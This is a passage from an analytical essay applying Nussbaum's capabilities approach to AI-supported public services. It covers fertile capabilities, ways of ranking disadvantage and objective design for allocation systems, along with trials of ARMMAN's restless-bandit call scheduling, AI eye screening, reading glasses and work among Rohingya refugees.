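| Build the factory by the river | 720 (80%) | 5 (5%) | 725 |
| Build it elsewhere, at a higher cost | 630 (70%) | 75 (75%) | 705 |

The riverside site has more votes. But if the town ranks each proposal by its support in the group that favours it least, the other site wins by 70% to 5%. A total would not have shown how strongly the riverside residents objected, or that most people in both groups could accept the other site.

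This works only if the people most affected take part and the software identifies them as a distinct group. Chipo could not use a written platform without help. If only ten people lived by the river, the software might place them in a larger group whose members agreed with them about most other things. Bondi and colleagues also mention small panels for marginalised groups. These could reach some of the people an online platform misses, but they are hard to assemble.

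Polis also cannot control what a government or company does with the results. Sometimes no proposal has support in every group, so somebody still has to choose. Nussbaum would limit that choice in advance. She thinks the law should forbid slavery even if a majority favours it, and her threshold would also rule out a factory that left riverside residents without the minimum of bodily health, even if the town voted for it.

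## When a fertile capability should come first

A threshold rules out some projects, but it does not determine where a government should start when it cannot afford to bring everyone up to the minimum in all ten capabilities. In Nussbaum's view, a government owes every citizen all ten, but some may "justly take priority", for instance because they are fertile or remove a corrosive disadvantage. Fertility can therefore change the order in which a government meets its obligations without cancelling any of them. A town that builds schools first still owes decent housing to the people waiting for it.

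### Parents who need their children's wages

Some poor parents in Gujarat feel they have to keep their children out of school because the family cannot live without the children's wages. Nussbaum calls this a tragic choice because, whichever option the parents choose, someone loses a thing that justice entitles them to, and in a just society nobody would have to bear that loss. She thinks that asking how much schooling is worth how much income, as an economist would, leaves this out.

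A tragic choice can still have a better and a worse answer. Sen argues that we cannot rank the options in such cases, and Nussbaum replies with the example of Eteocles in Aeschylus's *Seven against Thebes*. Killing his brother was a horrible wrong, but letting the city fall would clearly have been worse. Similarly, parents may be right to send a child to work if the family would otherwise starve, even though the child loses an education she had a right to.

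Nussbaum sees such a choice as a reason for a government to change the circumstances that produced it. Her example is Kerala, another Indian state, which introduced flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal. She says the meal more than made up for the lost wages and that the programme "has virtually wiped out illiteracy in the state". India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in government schools.

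### Did school meals make Kerala literate?

Other accounts of Kerala give school meals a much smaller role, if any. *Issues in School Education in Contemporary Kerala* (Chandrasekhar, Ramachandran and Ramakumar, 2001) reports that 81.6% of people over seven in Kerala were already literate in 1981, compared with 43.6% across India. According to PM POSHAN's *Pradhan Mantri Poshan Shakti Nirman*, an official history of India's school meals, Kerala had a universal programme for primary pupils by the mid-1980s. The state may have fed some children earlier, so these dates don't establish whether meals contributed to its high literacy.

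Literacy rates by age are more informative. In 1986–87, 91.3% of rural women in Kerala aged 25 to 34 were literate, compared with 32.5% in rural India. These women were of primary-school age between the late 1950s and the early 1970s.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues give three reasons for Kerala's lead. People there saw early that mass education required mass schooling, social movements fought the barriers of class, caste and sex, and the state paid for schools. In 1975 Kerala spent 5.8% of its income on education, while India spent 2.7%. The three reasons don't include meals or flexible hours.

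The struggle over caste was sometimes violent. In 1914 Ayyankali, a leader of the Pulaya caste, tried to enrol a girl from a caste treated as untouchable in a government school. Upper-caste people attacked the Pulayas and burned the school down. Farm labourers then went on strike, which they won when the government stepped in.

Accounts of child labour support the same conclusion. Karmayog's *Education and its Effect on Child Labour* quotes Myron Weiner, who attributed the decline of child labour in Kerala to the expansion of schools and said the government had made no special effort to end it. In 1971, 1.9% of children in Kerala worked, compared with 7.1% in India. Frontline, an Indian news magazine, likewise credits the dismantling of caste, sex and class barriers.

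Meals may still have kept some of the poorest children in school. But Nussbaum makes this tragic choice look easier to remove than it was, since Kerala needed decades of protest and public spending to do so. Kerala's success was also uneven. For every 100 pupils who enrolled in the first class in 1990–91, about 75 were enrolled in the tenth class nine years later. Among Adivasi pupils, who belong to India's indigenous groups, the figure was 35.

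Kerala is better evidence that education is fertile. Kannan (1999), in *Poverty Alleviation as Advancing Basic Human Capabilities*, calls education the central process behind the state's other gains. Between 1973–74 and 1993–94, the share of people in income poverty fell from 59.8% to 25.4%, although income per person grew by less than 1% a year for much of that time. In 1997, 12 of every 1,000 babies in Kerala died in infancy, compared with 71 in India as a whole. But Kerala's governments also pursued land reform, health care and food security, and migrants sent money home from abroad, so education alone does not explain these gains.

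### Finding the worst off without agreed weights

A government that wants to help the worst off has to know who they are. If well-being has several parts that can't be reduced to one, this means weighing ill health against loneliness, for example. Wolff calls this the indexing problem. He told Berges that he had some sympathy for avoiding it by treating each need separately, with medical care for the sick and better housing for the badly housed. But no budget covers every need, so the government still has to compare needs to decide which to cut. He thinks the problem is less pressing in very poor countries, where so many people fall below a basic minimum that helping them is plainly urgent.

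Wolff and de-Shalit would check whether the same people come last under many sets of weights, so that no one has to choose a single set. Suppose three people have the scores below, out of 10, and three citizens disagree about which capability should count double.

| | Health | Literacy | Friendship | Average if health counts double | Average if literacy counts double | Average if friendship counts double |
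|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalia | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Efe | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Farid | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6.25 | 5.0 | 5.75 |

Dalia comes last every time, although Farid reads less well than she does. A citizen who cared equally about health and friendship would rank him below her only if they gave literacy more than five sixths of the total weight. Wolff would call Dalia's position "robust". The order of Efe and Farid is "weighting-sensitive" because it changes with the weights. The government can help Dalia first without deciding whether Efe or Farid is worse off.

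Such a survey would be slow and expensive, so as a shortcut Wolff suggests looking for people who are badly off in several ways at once. This could miss someone with a single overwhelming disadvantage. A man who cannot speak, write or sign, but is healthy, well housed and close to his family, might not look especially badly off on a list of ten items.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that little data on disadvantage is available for such rankings, and that a government could use the difficulty of the research as an excuse for doing little. The reviewer also thinks these rankings are less transparent than cost-benefit analysis and may give special interests more influence.

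After finding Dalia, the government still has to decide what to do for her. Wolff wants governments to break up clusters of disadvantage until people can seriously disagree about which group is worst off. He thinks such a society would be much closer to equality than ours. But some ways of breaking up clusters are bad, such as making well-off people ill, which would weaken the link between poverty and illness without helping anyone who is poor.

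Wolff thinks the good way to reduce the clustering of disadvantages is to prevent corrosive disadvantages and build up fertile functionings. De-Shalit and Wolff's examples of corrosive disadvantages are drug addiction, homelessness and possibly uncontrollable debt. It also matters who gets the help. If Farid takes a reading course and then finds a job, the course was fertile for him, but the disadvantages of Dalia, who didn't get that help, are as clustered as before.

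### One budget and two groups

Suppose a government agency can afford only one of two AI projects (the figures are invented). A reading tutor would bring 100 people up to the threshold for literacy. Communication aids that turn eye movements into speech would bring 40 severely disabled people up to a threshold for communication. Both groups would later cross further thresholds, for example in health or employment.

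| | Reading tutor | Communication aids |
|---|---|---|
| People who cross the first threshold | 100 | 40 |
| Further crossings in other capabilities | 60 | 20 |
| Total crossings | 160 | 60 |
| Further crossings per person helped | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If every crossing counts the same, the tutor wins by 160 to 60. Now let v be the average value of a crossing in the second project, compared with one in the first. The aids come out ahead only if

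60v > 160, so v > 2.67

Fertility has little to do with this result. Even with no further crossings, v would have to be more than 2.5, because the tutor reaches 2.5 times as many people for the same money. An agency that said it chose reading for its fertility would be choosing it mostly for its low cost per person.

| View | Which project should come first |
|---|---|
| Count crossings | The tutor |
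| Utilitarianism | Whichever adds more well-being, so the aids if their crossings add more than 2.67 times as much on average |
| Sen | The aids if all reasonable weights put v above 2.67, the tutor if all put it below, and no ranking if they disagree |
| Wolff and de-Shalit | The project for the group that stays at the bottom under most weightings |
| Nussbaum | Either could come first, but both groups have a claim |

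Under Wolff and de-Shalit's method, the aids would probably come first if the 40 disabled people also lack work, money and friends. The aids might not come first if the disabled people have good care and the 100 people who cannot read are poor, ill and isolated.

Nussbaum has no formula for such cases. She holds that people who need more help to reach the threshold should get more, which favours the aids, but her argument from fertility slightly favours the tutor. She would reject the idea that 160 crossings simply outweigh 60, because the people who miss out are still below a minimum the government owes them. An agency that funds the tutor first therefore needs a plan for the other 40.

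The order matters less if the second project soon follows. With the same budget every year, the agency could pay for the tutor this year and the aids next year. But if 1,000 people in the region cannot read, and the agency always picks the project with the larger total, the 40 would wait ten years, or longer if more people who could not read moved in. Splitting the budget equally would produce 110 crossings a year, if costs are proportional, and neither group would have to wait for the other.

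### Using people as means

Under Nussbaum's principle of each person as an end, the goal is capabilities for every person, and no one may be used as a means to the capabilities of others. Ranking capabilities by fertility can come close to using people this way. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an old saying that "literate men have literate sons; literate women have literate children", and report that fewer children die where mothers have more schooling. A ministry that taught women to read only for their children's sake would have no reason to teach women without children.

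Nussbaum can reply that the reason for owing people something differs from the reason for providing it first. A childless woman has as strong a claim to literacy as a mother, and the capability's fertility can affect only how soon each of them gets a place on a course. Kannan makes a related distinction between "human resource development", in which educated and healthy people are a resource for raising economic welfare, and "human development", in which their education and health also matter in themselves.

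Play raises the same problem for capabilities. Nussbaum thinks play is part of a worthwhile life as well as useful for other things, but a ranking by fertility could easily put it last every year. Keeping play on the list solves this only if low-ranked capabilities have a guaranteed share of the budget or a date by which the government will secure them. Otherwise, a child could grow up before play's turn comes.

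### Favouring people who are easy to help

Sen objected to maximising total welfare because it moves money away from disabled people, and his objection also applies to maximising fertile gains. Suppose an agency in Kerala paid for school places and wanted as many pupils as possible to reach the tenth class. Among pupils who started in 1990–91, pupils in general were about twice as likely as Adivasi pupils to get that far, so the agency would do better by passing over Adivasi pupils, who most needed the help.

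Discrimination can also make the communication aids look less fertile. If employers became more willing to hire disabled people and the further crossings rose from 20 to 60, the aids' total would be 100, and each of their crossings would need to count only 1.6 times as much as one of the tutor's. An agency that uses the original figures makes disabled people wait longer because employers already discriminate against them.

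One remedy is to use fertility to decide how to help people, but not whom to help. The agency would first decide to help the 40, for example because they are robustly among the worst off, and then ask whether speech, transport or a personal assistant would do most to expand their other capabilities.

In the example, this means 100 fewer crossings, and people will disagree about how large a loss is acceptable. Nussbaum says that in hard cases her approach identifies what matters without fixing the final weights, so it gives no exact answer when helping one person takes as many resources as helping a thousand.

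### Pushing people into a functioning

Many fertile effects, such as help from friends, depend on what people actually do. An agency that wants these effects has a motive to make people attend, eat or socialise instead of leaving the choice to them.

Nussbaum's exception for compulsory schooling makes it harder to object to compelling adults, because a compulsory reading course at the age of 40 would also widen a person's later options. Almost any functioning supports some later capability, so the same reasoning could justify making many other functionings compulsory. She also leaves open whether people should be free to use hard drugs, and calling addiction corrosive strengthens the case for stopping them.

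The best reply is that adults already have practical reason, one of the ten capabilities. Overriding an adult's decision damages that capability now for the sake of other capabilities she may gain later and may not want.

Begon (2013), in *Policy Without Paternalism*, argues that Nussbaum's theory is open to the charge of paternalism because it relies on an account of what a flourishing life must contain. Begon would define capabilities as opportunities to control certain areas of life rather than opportunities to perform particular functionings. One of Begon's test cases is asexuality. An asexual person may have no use for the opportunities for sexual satisfaction on Nussbaum's list, but control over that part of life is still valuable to her.

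A simple test for a project is whether people who refuse it are left no worse off than if it had never existed. A voluntary reading course passes, and so does a school meal, since a family that keeps its child at home loses nothing it had before. Making an existing food ration depend on attending lessons fails. The test is lenient, though, because it allows a new ration that comes with compulsory lessons, even though a hungry woman can hardly refuse it.

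### What to put in an AI system's objective

Some AI systems allocate scarce help, such as hours with a human tutor, and their designers have to specify what the system should maximise. The number of people who cross a capability threshold is a poor choice because it rewards helping those just below it. If the threshold is 50 points, raising one person from 49 to 50 counts as a success, while raising another from 10 to 45 does not count. Nussbaum wants governments to move people closer to the threshold even when they cannot yet get them above it.

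It would be better to maximise the reduction in the total shortfall. For capability j, this is

Sⱼ = Σᵢ max(0, tⱼ − xᵢⱼ)

where tⱼ is the threshold and xᵢⱼ is person i's level. On this measure the first person's gain counts for 1 point and the second person's for 35. Gains above the threshold count for nothing, so the system has no reason to spend more on people who already have enough.

The system would still favour people who are cheap to help, so it also needs a floor. Designers can require that no plan push anyone below a threshold or make anyone already below it worse off. If they instead required everyone to reach every threshold, the software would find no solution when the budget was too small. They can also reserve a minimum share of the help for each group that would otherwise wait indefinitely. In the budget example, reserving half the money for the communication aids would reduce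 the total from 160 crossings to 110. The agency would then know that the floor meant 50 fewer crossings, and the public could debate whether the share was right.

Wolff and de-Shalit's method suggests that a system serving several capabilities could work out the best plan under many sets of weights, rather than combining the shortfalls into one score. If the same plan is best nearly every time, the exact weights hardly matter. Otherwise, people should choose the plan.

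It is safer to use fertility to choose which capability a project serves than to score each applicant. A model trained on past records would predict few further gains for people whom employers used to reject, and those people would then get less help. Further gains are also only forecasts when the system makes its decision, so an agency should keep them separate from observed results.

Whether people can use the system when they want to is a better objective than how much they use it, because rewarding usage would reward pestering them.

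Finally, the agency should report results separately for each capability and for the groups most likely to lose out, including people the system made worse off. An overall average can hide a large change in a small group. For example, if one pupil in 100 were Adivasi, increasing the share of Adivasi pupils who reached the tenth class from 35% to 70% would raise the overall share by only about a third of a percentage point.

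## Health: from AI-supported care to work and schooling

Good health often makes work and study easier, so an AI system that improves people's health might also help them earn or learn more. This happens only if every step between the software and the job or classroom works. Researchers have tested some of these steps for maternal health in India and for eyesight.

| Link | Have researchers tested it? | Result |
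|---|---|---|
| An algorithm chooses whom a health worker phones, and more women keep listening to health messages | Yes, in randomised trials | Listening fell less |
| Women who listen more look after their health better | Partly | One or two practices may have improved |
| Better maternal health leads to work or schooling | Not in these studies | Unknown |
| AI reads photographs of the eye, and more patients go to an eye clinic | Yes, in randomised trials | Attendance rose |
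| Patients who go to the clinic keep their sight and their jobs | Not in the results of these trials | Unknown |
| People who can see close work earn more | Yes, in a randomised trial without AI | Income rose |

### Choosing which women to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs a free service called mMitra, which phones women with recorded messages about pregnancy and infant care. Each message lasts a minute or two, and the calls continue until the child is one year old. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can resolve a problem or encourage a woman to keep listening, but ARMMAN can make only a few hundred of these calls a week and has thousands of women to reach.

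ARMMAN and a team of AI researchers treated this as a "restless bandit" problem. "Bandit" is an old name for a slot machine, and in the basic problem a gambler chooses which of several machines to play. In the restless version, the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them. Each woman corresponds to a machine, and phoning her to playing it. She counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The model requires four probabilities that she will be engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call.

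The woman most likely to respond next week is not always the best one to call. Suppose two women have stopped listening (the figures are invented).

| | Meena | Rekha |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of listening next week after a call | 90% | 20% |
| Once she is listening, chance of still listening a week later | 50% | 90% |

Calling Meena adds 0.4 weeks of listening and has no later effect, because she often stops and restarts on her own. If Rekha starts again, she will listen for ten weeks on average, so calling her adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 weeks. A planner who looked only one week ahead would call Meena. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which this short-sighted rule sometimes did worse than picking women at random.

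Finding the best schedule for thousands of women would take far too much computing, so the system ranks them by a shortcut called the Whittle index. Imagine that the planner earns a bonus, λ, for every week it leaves a woman alone. Her index is the smallest bonus that makes leaving her alone as good as calling her:

W(s) = inf{λ : Q_λ(s, p) = Q_λ(s, a)}

Here s is her current state. Q_λ is the expected total of future listening and bonuses without a call to her this week (p) or with one (a). Health workers then phone the women with the highest indices.

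Few women had received a live call, so there was little data on how any one woman would respond. Mate and colleagues therefore sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns and pooled the data within each cluster. The system assigned each new participant to a cluster based on her age, education, income, phone ownership and other registration details.

### The field trials

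In 2021 Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three equal groups and followed them for seven weeks. All the women received the recorded messages. In one group, ARMMAN made no extra calls. In each of the other two, health workers phoned about 225 women a week, choosing them by the algorithm's ranking in one group and by order of enrolment in the other.

The researchers compared the number of women listening each week with the number at the start, and added up the shortfalls. The total was 1,944 in the group without extra calls. Calls chosen by the algorithm reduced it by 622, or 32% (p = 0.044). Calls in order of enrolment reduced it by only 101, which could easily be due to chance. The shortfall was 28% smaller with the algorithm than with enrolment order, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.098).

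Health workers made about 1,575 calls in each group. With the algorithm, they gained roughly one extra week of listening for every two and a half calls, compared with one for every 16 calls made in order of enrolment. The algorithm greatly improved how ARMMAN used its staff, but the benefit to each woman was small, since a week of listening could mean as little as half a minute of one message.

The first version learned to predict women's behaviour accurately and then used those predictions to choose whom to call. A later version used "decision-focused learning", which trains a model to make predictions that lead to good choices, so an error about a woman whom nobody would call anyway did not matter. Verma and colleagues report that, in a six-week trial with 9,000 women, this version reduced the loss of listeners by 31%, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict accurately.

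### From listening to health

Listening to more health messages improves health only if the messages are effective. The best evidence comes from Kilkari, the Indian government's much larger service of the same kind. In *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 5,095 pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh to receive up to 72 recorded messages or none. The messages had no clear effect on exclusive breastfeeding, the main outcome. Among women assigned to the messages, use of modern reversible contraception was 3.7 percentage points higher, and slightly more of their children had their vaccinations at ten weeks. Most other outcomes did not change.

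Condoms accounted for much of the increase in contraception, and LeFevre and colleagues point out that husbands may have listened to some of the calls. In the invented advice service described earlier, Binta couldn't ask private questions because her husband controlled the phone. In this trial, a shared phone may have helped because the message reached both partners. But the trial included only women who could use a phone during the day, and in 2015 only 19.1% of rural women in Madhya Pradesh had a phone they could use themselves.

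In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether phoning women selected by the algorithm changed what they did. They randomly divided 34,453 mMitra participants into two groups, and the algorithm selected women in both. In early 2024, health workers phoned the selected women in only one group, so those in the other served as a comparison. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to later asked her about her health and her baby.

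Among women who had received a call, 30.6% were still taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of the others (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.098). The third improvement Dasgupta and colleagues highlight is in answers about the baby's birth weight, where the average score rose from 0.766 to 0.836 (p = 0.008).

The study's birth-weight result does not support its conclusion that mothers knew more, because the scoring counted an answer as correct only if the baby weighed 2.5 kg or more. A mother who accurately reported 2.2 kg would have scored nothing. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew the weight. The higher score could mean that the babies were heavier, which would matter more than knowledge, but the study did not set out to test this.

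The calcium result is also uncertain. Dasgupta and colleagues report results for 22 questions, two with p-values below 0.05. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least two such results. These figures exclude the last of three cohorts, in which the calls made no clear difference to the answers. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that women in that cohort were already listening enough to learn the main points.

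The researchers also excluded the women who did not answer a health worker's call, about 23% of those selected for one. They could not exclude the equivalent women from the comparison group, because no health worker had tried to phone them. This could bias the comparison, since women who answer such calls may be more likely to have their own phone and to take supplements anyway. Everyone in the comparison did answer the survey call, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues' earlier *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024), which kept the women who had not answered, was inconclusive.

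None of this evidence covers effects on work or schooling. To study these effects, ARMMAN could ask the same women two or three years later whether they had gone back to paid work, and whether their older daughters had stayed in school or left to look after the baby.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The scheduling system, called SAHELI, went into regular use in April 2022 and had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the research project ended in summer 2025. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026), which covers January to March, describes mMitra's work in 38 public health facilities in Mumbai and five hospitals in Pune but does not mention the algorithm. The AI work it does report is on chatbots, one of which answers women's questions about pregnancy and infant care and grew from 20 users to more than 6,500 within months. Women sent 14% of their questions as voice messages,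 which suggests that the chatbot reaches some women who find writing difficult.

Kilkari would have given the algorithm a far larger audience. According to ARMMAN's *mMitra* web page, Google DeepMind was helping to develop AI models for Kilkari, and the models needed the health ministry's approval. But ARMMAN's role in running Kilkari ended in July 2026, after the service had reached almost 78 million women and children, according to ARMMAN's *Kilkari* page. ARMMAN now helps health workers enter data in JANANI, a national system of maternal and child health records that the government launched in May 2026.

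That addresses a problem that comes before the ones AI can solve. Madhusudan explains in *JANANI's Greatest Challenge Lies Beyond the Portal* that many women never received Kilkari's calls because the government had the wrong phone number for them, which ranking whom to call cannot fix.

Other AI health services in poor areas have also grown quickly. PROMPTS, a text-message service with AI-supported advice for mothers, had reached 4.4 million women in four African countries by 20 November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*). Jacaranda Health, which runs the service, says randomised trials have tested its impact. For daily monitoring, Jacaranda tracks figures such as how many messages arrive and how many questions its helpdesk resolves. These figures can quickly reveal a breakdown, but they do not show whether a woman who gets a prompt answer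 can reach a clinic.

Large falls in deaths can make a new system look more effective than the evidence shows. In Shahdol, a district of Madhya Pradesh, maternal deaths between January and November 2026 were 52.8% lower than in the same months of 2025, and infant deaths were 35.8% lower. IANS's *AI-based monitoring helps reduce maternal, infant deaths in MP's Shahdol* (2026) links this to software that phones women with high-risk pregnancies and alerts a medical officer if they report a problem. But the figures for the software's work cover only 9 to 25 November, when it monitored 3,649 women and identified 978 health problems, of which health workers had resolved 885. If it started that month, it can't explain a fall that began in January. The state's deputy chief minister also credited nutritional advice, regular monitoring and timely referrals.

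### Reading glasses and earnings

Stronger evidence that better health can raise income comes from a trial that did not involve AI. From around the age of 40, most people gradually lose the ability to focus on close objects, a condition called presbyopia. Cheap reading glasses correct it. *The effect on income of providing near vision correction to workers* (Sehrin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the THRIVE trial, which tested whether glasses would help people in rural Bangladesh earn more.

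The researchers found 824 people aged 35 to 65 with presbyopia who had never owned glasses. Many were farmers, weavers, shopkeepers or tailors, and only about a third could read. Half of them, chosen at random, received free glasses immediately, and the others received theirs eight months later. Both groups started with a median income of $35.30 a month. After eight months, the median was $47.10 in the group with glasses and still $35.30 in the other, a difference of about a third.

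The true effect could be much smaller or larger than a third. Incomes varied widely within each group, and the main statistical test compared changes in people's incomes, not the medians. In that test, people with glasses had 1.38 times the odds of a larger increase (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.78). Participants also reported their own incomes and knew whether they had received glasses, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In an earlier trial among tea pickers in Assam, glasses raised measured productivity by 21.7%.

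Sehrin and colleagues also suggest that glasses may help unemployed people return to work, because people without paid work at the start were more likely to report a large rise in income. This is weak evidence, because the analysis combined people with and without glasses, and because someone who earns nothing can only stay the same or earn more, whatever happens to their eyesight.

In the capabilities approach, seeing close work is a functioning, and for these workers it appears to be fertile. The participants needed little else to make use of the glasses because they already had trades, and 88% of those who received glasses were using them eight months later. The trial did not measure what the extra income let people do, or whether the women who earned it could decide how to spend it.

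Not every improvement in health has this effect. Sehrin and colleagues reviewed trials of mosquito nets, extra calories and iron supplements. No trial showed a gain in productivity or income of more than 15%, and many showed no benefit. So even if ARMMAN's calls persuade women to take iron, we cannot assume that these women will earn more.

Better eyesight may also help people learn and control their own money. Sehrin and colleagues cite a trial in China in which free glasses improved children's school results. In Bangladesh, the government pays social benefits through mobile phones, and *Prevalence of presbyopia among social safety net beneficiaries* found presbyopia in 62.6% of the recipients examined. The THRIFT trial is testing whether glasses and basic training help recipients with presbyopia use mobile banking. If they do, recipients may no longer have to hand their phone, and control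 of their money, to someone else.

### AI eye screening

AI eye screening mostly looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. A technician photographs the patient's eyes, and software assesses whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Patients can have the result before they leave, whereas in many poor countries they may otherwise wait weeks for a person to examine the photographs.

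The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested whether a faster result makes patients more likely to go to the clinic. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the software referred 275 of the 827 people screened. Of those who got their results immediately, 51.5% went for further care, compared with 39.6% of those who got them later (p = 0.048), so almost half of the patients with immediate results still did not go.

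*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening. Results varied considerably between the studies, and the confidence interval runs from 1.18 to 3.03. Four of the six also used the quick result to encourage patients to seek care, and the effect was largest where clinics had changed whom they referred. The software made a better service possible but was not the only cause of the improvement.

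*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of similar studies, points out that those studies lacked data on photographs too poor for the software to read. Patients with such photographs may leave without a result, so a study that omits them will make the service look better than it is.

These studies report results on attendance, not work or schooling. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a larger trial, with 2,364 participants. The trial's main outcome is also whether patients who need a specialist go to the clinic. Attendance is a sensible first outcome because patients have to go to the clinic to get treatment.

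The result from THRIVE cannot fill the gap. Reading glasses restore close vision at once, so workers can earn more within months, but treatment for retinopathy mainly prevents later sight loss. A tailor who is treated might therefore keep her job for another ten years without earning any more. This would be a gain in capability security, and a trial would need to follow patients for years to detect it.

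### When an algorithm optimises the wrong thing

ARMMAN's algorithm maximises listening as a proxy for ARMMAN's goal of healthier mothers and babies. Proxies are often unavoidable because the real goal takes too long to measure, but a system can do very well on a proxy and still fail the people it is meant to help.

The best-known case is the health-risk algorithm described earlier, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. It used spending as a stand-in for medical need, and hospitals used its scores to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs treatment worth $10,000 a year. One receives all of it, and the other, who has trouble getting to a doctor, receives half. An algorithm that predicted their spending perfectly would give the second patient a lower score, so more accurate predictions would not help her. If she then missed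 out on the extra care, her spending and her score might stay low.

Black patients were more often in the second patient's position. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the scores for this would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This case is historical and does not show how current products behave. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed 84% of the bias they had measured. A 2024 US federal rule required health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support patient care decisions. Predicting illness is still imperfect because someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs.

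ARMMAN's proxy has a different weakness. A woman whose husband keeps the phone may be unlikely to listen more after a call, so the algorithm gives her a low priority. Even if the prediction is correct, she may be the one who most needs help. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) used education and income as signs of disadvantage when testing for fairness. This test can show whether poorer women get fewer calls, but it does not help women whom no phone call will reach. ARMMAN could use low scores to decide where to send a health worker.

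### Healthier but more alone

An AI system that improves people's health may still weaken other capabilities. In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies* (2010), the philosopher Coeckelbergh considers four objections to replacing human care with AI: that care should be good, private, real and felt by someone. He concludes that none of them justifies rejecting such technology in general. But they do require a fuller account of good care, which he provides using Nussbaum's ten capabilities. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his view, treating patients with dignity includes treating them as unique people who belong to a community.

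Suppose a nurse visits an elderly man three times a week to check his blood pressure, and a hospital replaces the visits with a monitor and an automated voice. His blood pressure may be just as well controlled, but if the nurse was his only regular visitor, he has lost much of his affiliation. A trial that measured only blood pressure would not detect this harm. The loss could later damage his health too, since affiliation may itself be a fertile capability.

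The result depends on what the AI replaces. SAHELI selected which women to phone, but health workers still made the calls. For some women, ARMMAN's chatbot replaces a conversation with a nurse. Others would get no answer without it, so they lose no human contact by using it. The chatbot may also give women more control over their care if they can ask it questions they would be embarrassed to ask a nurse.

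People can also lose control over their care without losing company. Software like Shahdol's, which phones pregnant women and reports problems to an official, may save lives. But a woman may want advice without wanting the official to know her symptoms, and she has more control if she can refuse the calls and still get ordinary care. Pareto and Coeckelbergh argue that the ethics of care robots should consider human freedom more broadly, not just the individual user. For the monitoring software, this would include whether a district that adopts it still employs enough health workers for women to have a choice. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) reports that these workers are already stretched.

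Researchers could measure such losses in trials at little extra cost. Where they already ask patients about their health, they could also ask how often patients speak to a health worker, whether patients can refuse the technology, and whether they feel able to question its advice.

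## Work: what a job secures besides income

Bondi and colleagues count being able to work as a fertile functioning. One obvious reason is pay. If that were the only reason, government cash payments would bring the same benefits, and losing a job to AI would not harm anyone who received enough money to replace the wage. To find out whether a job provides anything besides income, researchers have to give some people work and others the same money without it.

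### The same money with and without a job

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in the camps in southern Bangladesh where hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live. Bangladesh bars them from formal jobs, and many are idle for hours a day. At the start, 78% of the 745 adults in the trial screened positive for depression.

The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three groups for eight weeks.

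| Group | Blocks | Weekly payment | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) | Answered a five-minute survey each week |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) | Answered the same survey |
| Job | 83 | About 450 taka | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week |

The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark pictures on a worksheet to record what 15 neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day and did not require reading. The pay was 450 taka, enough to roughly double what a refugee consumed in a week.

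On an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction and similar measures, the job group scored 0.21 points higher than the control group. That difference combines the effects of the work and the pay, and comparing the job group with the cash group shows what the work adds. The cash group scored only 0.06 points higher than the control group, which could be due to chance, so the work seems to account for most of the benefit.

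The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. In another study in the camps, a year-long programme with 44 weekly counselling sessions reduced it by 0.15. People with jobs also reported fewer days of illness, did better on memory and arithmetic tests, and took more risks in a game played for real money. Cash alone had little effect on any of these outcomes.

Afterwards, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work. About 70% were willing to work without pay, and 55% did so even though they could have earned 200 taka by answering a short survey instead. (The abstract of Hussam and colleagues' published version gives the share willing to forgo cash as 66%.) People this poor would hardly turn down money to please a researcher, so they probably valued the work.

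The benefits seem to have come from working, not just from having a job. Each extra day since someone had last worked lowered their reported well-being by about 0.1 standard deviations. The functioning mattered here, and an unused job offer would probably have helped much less.

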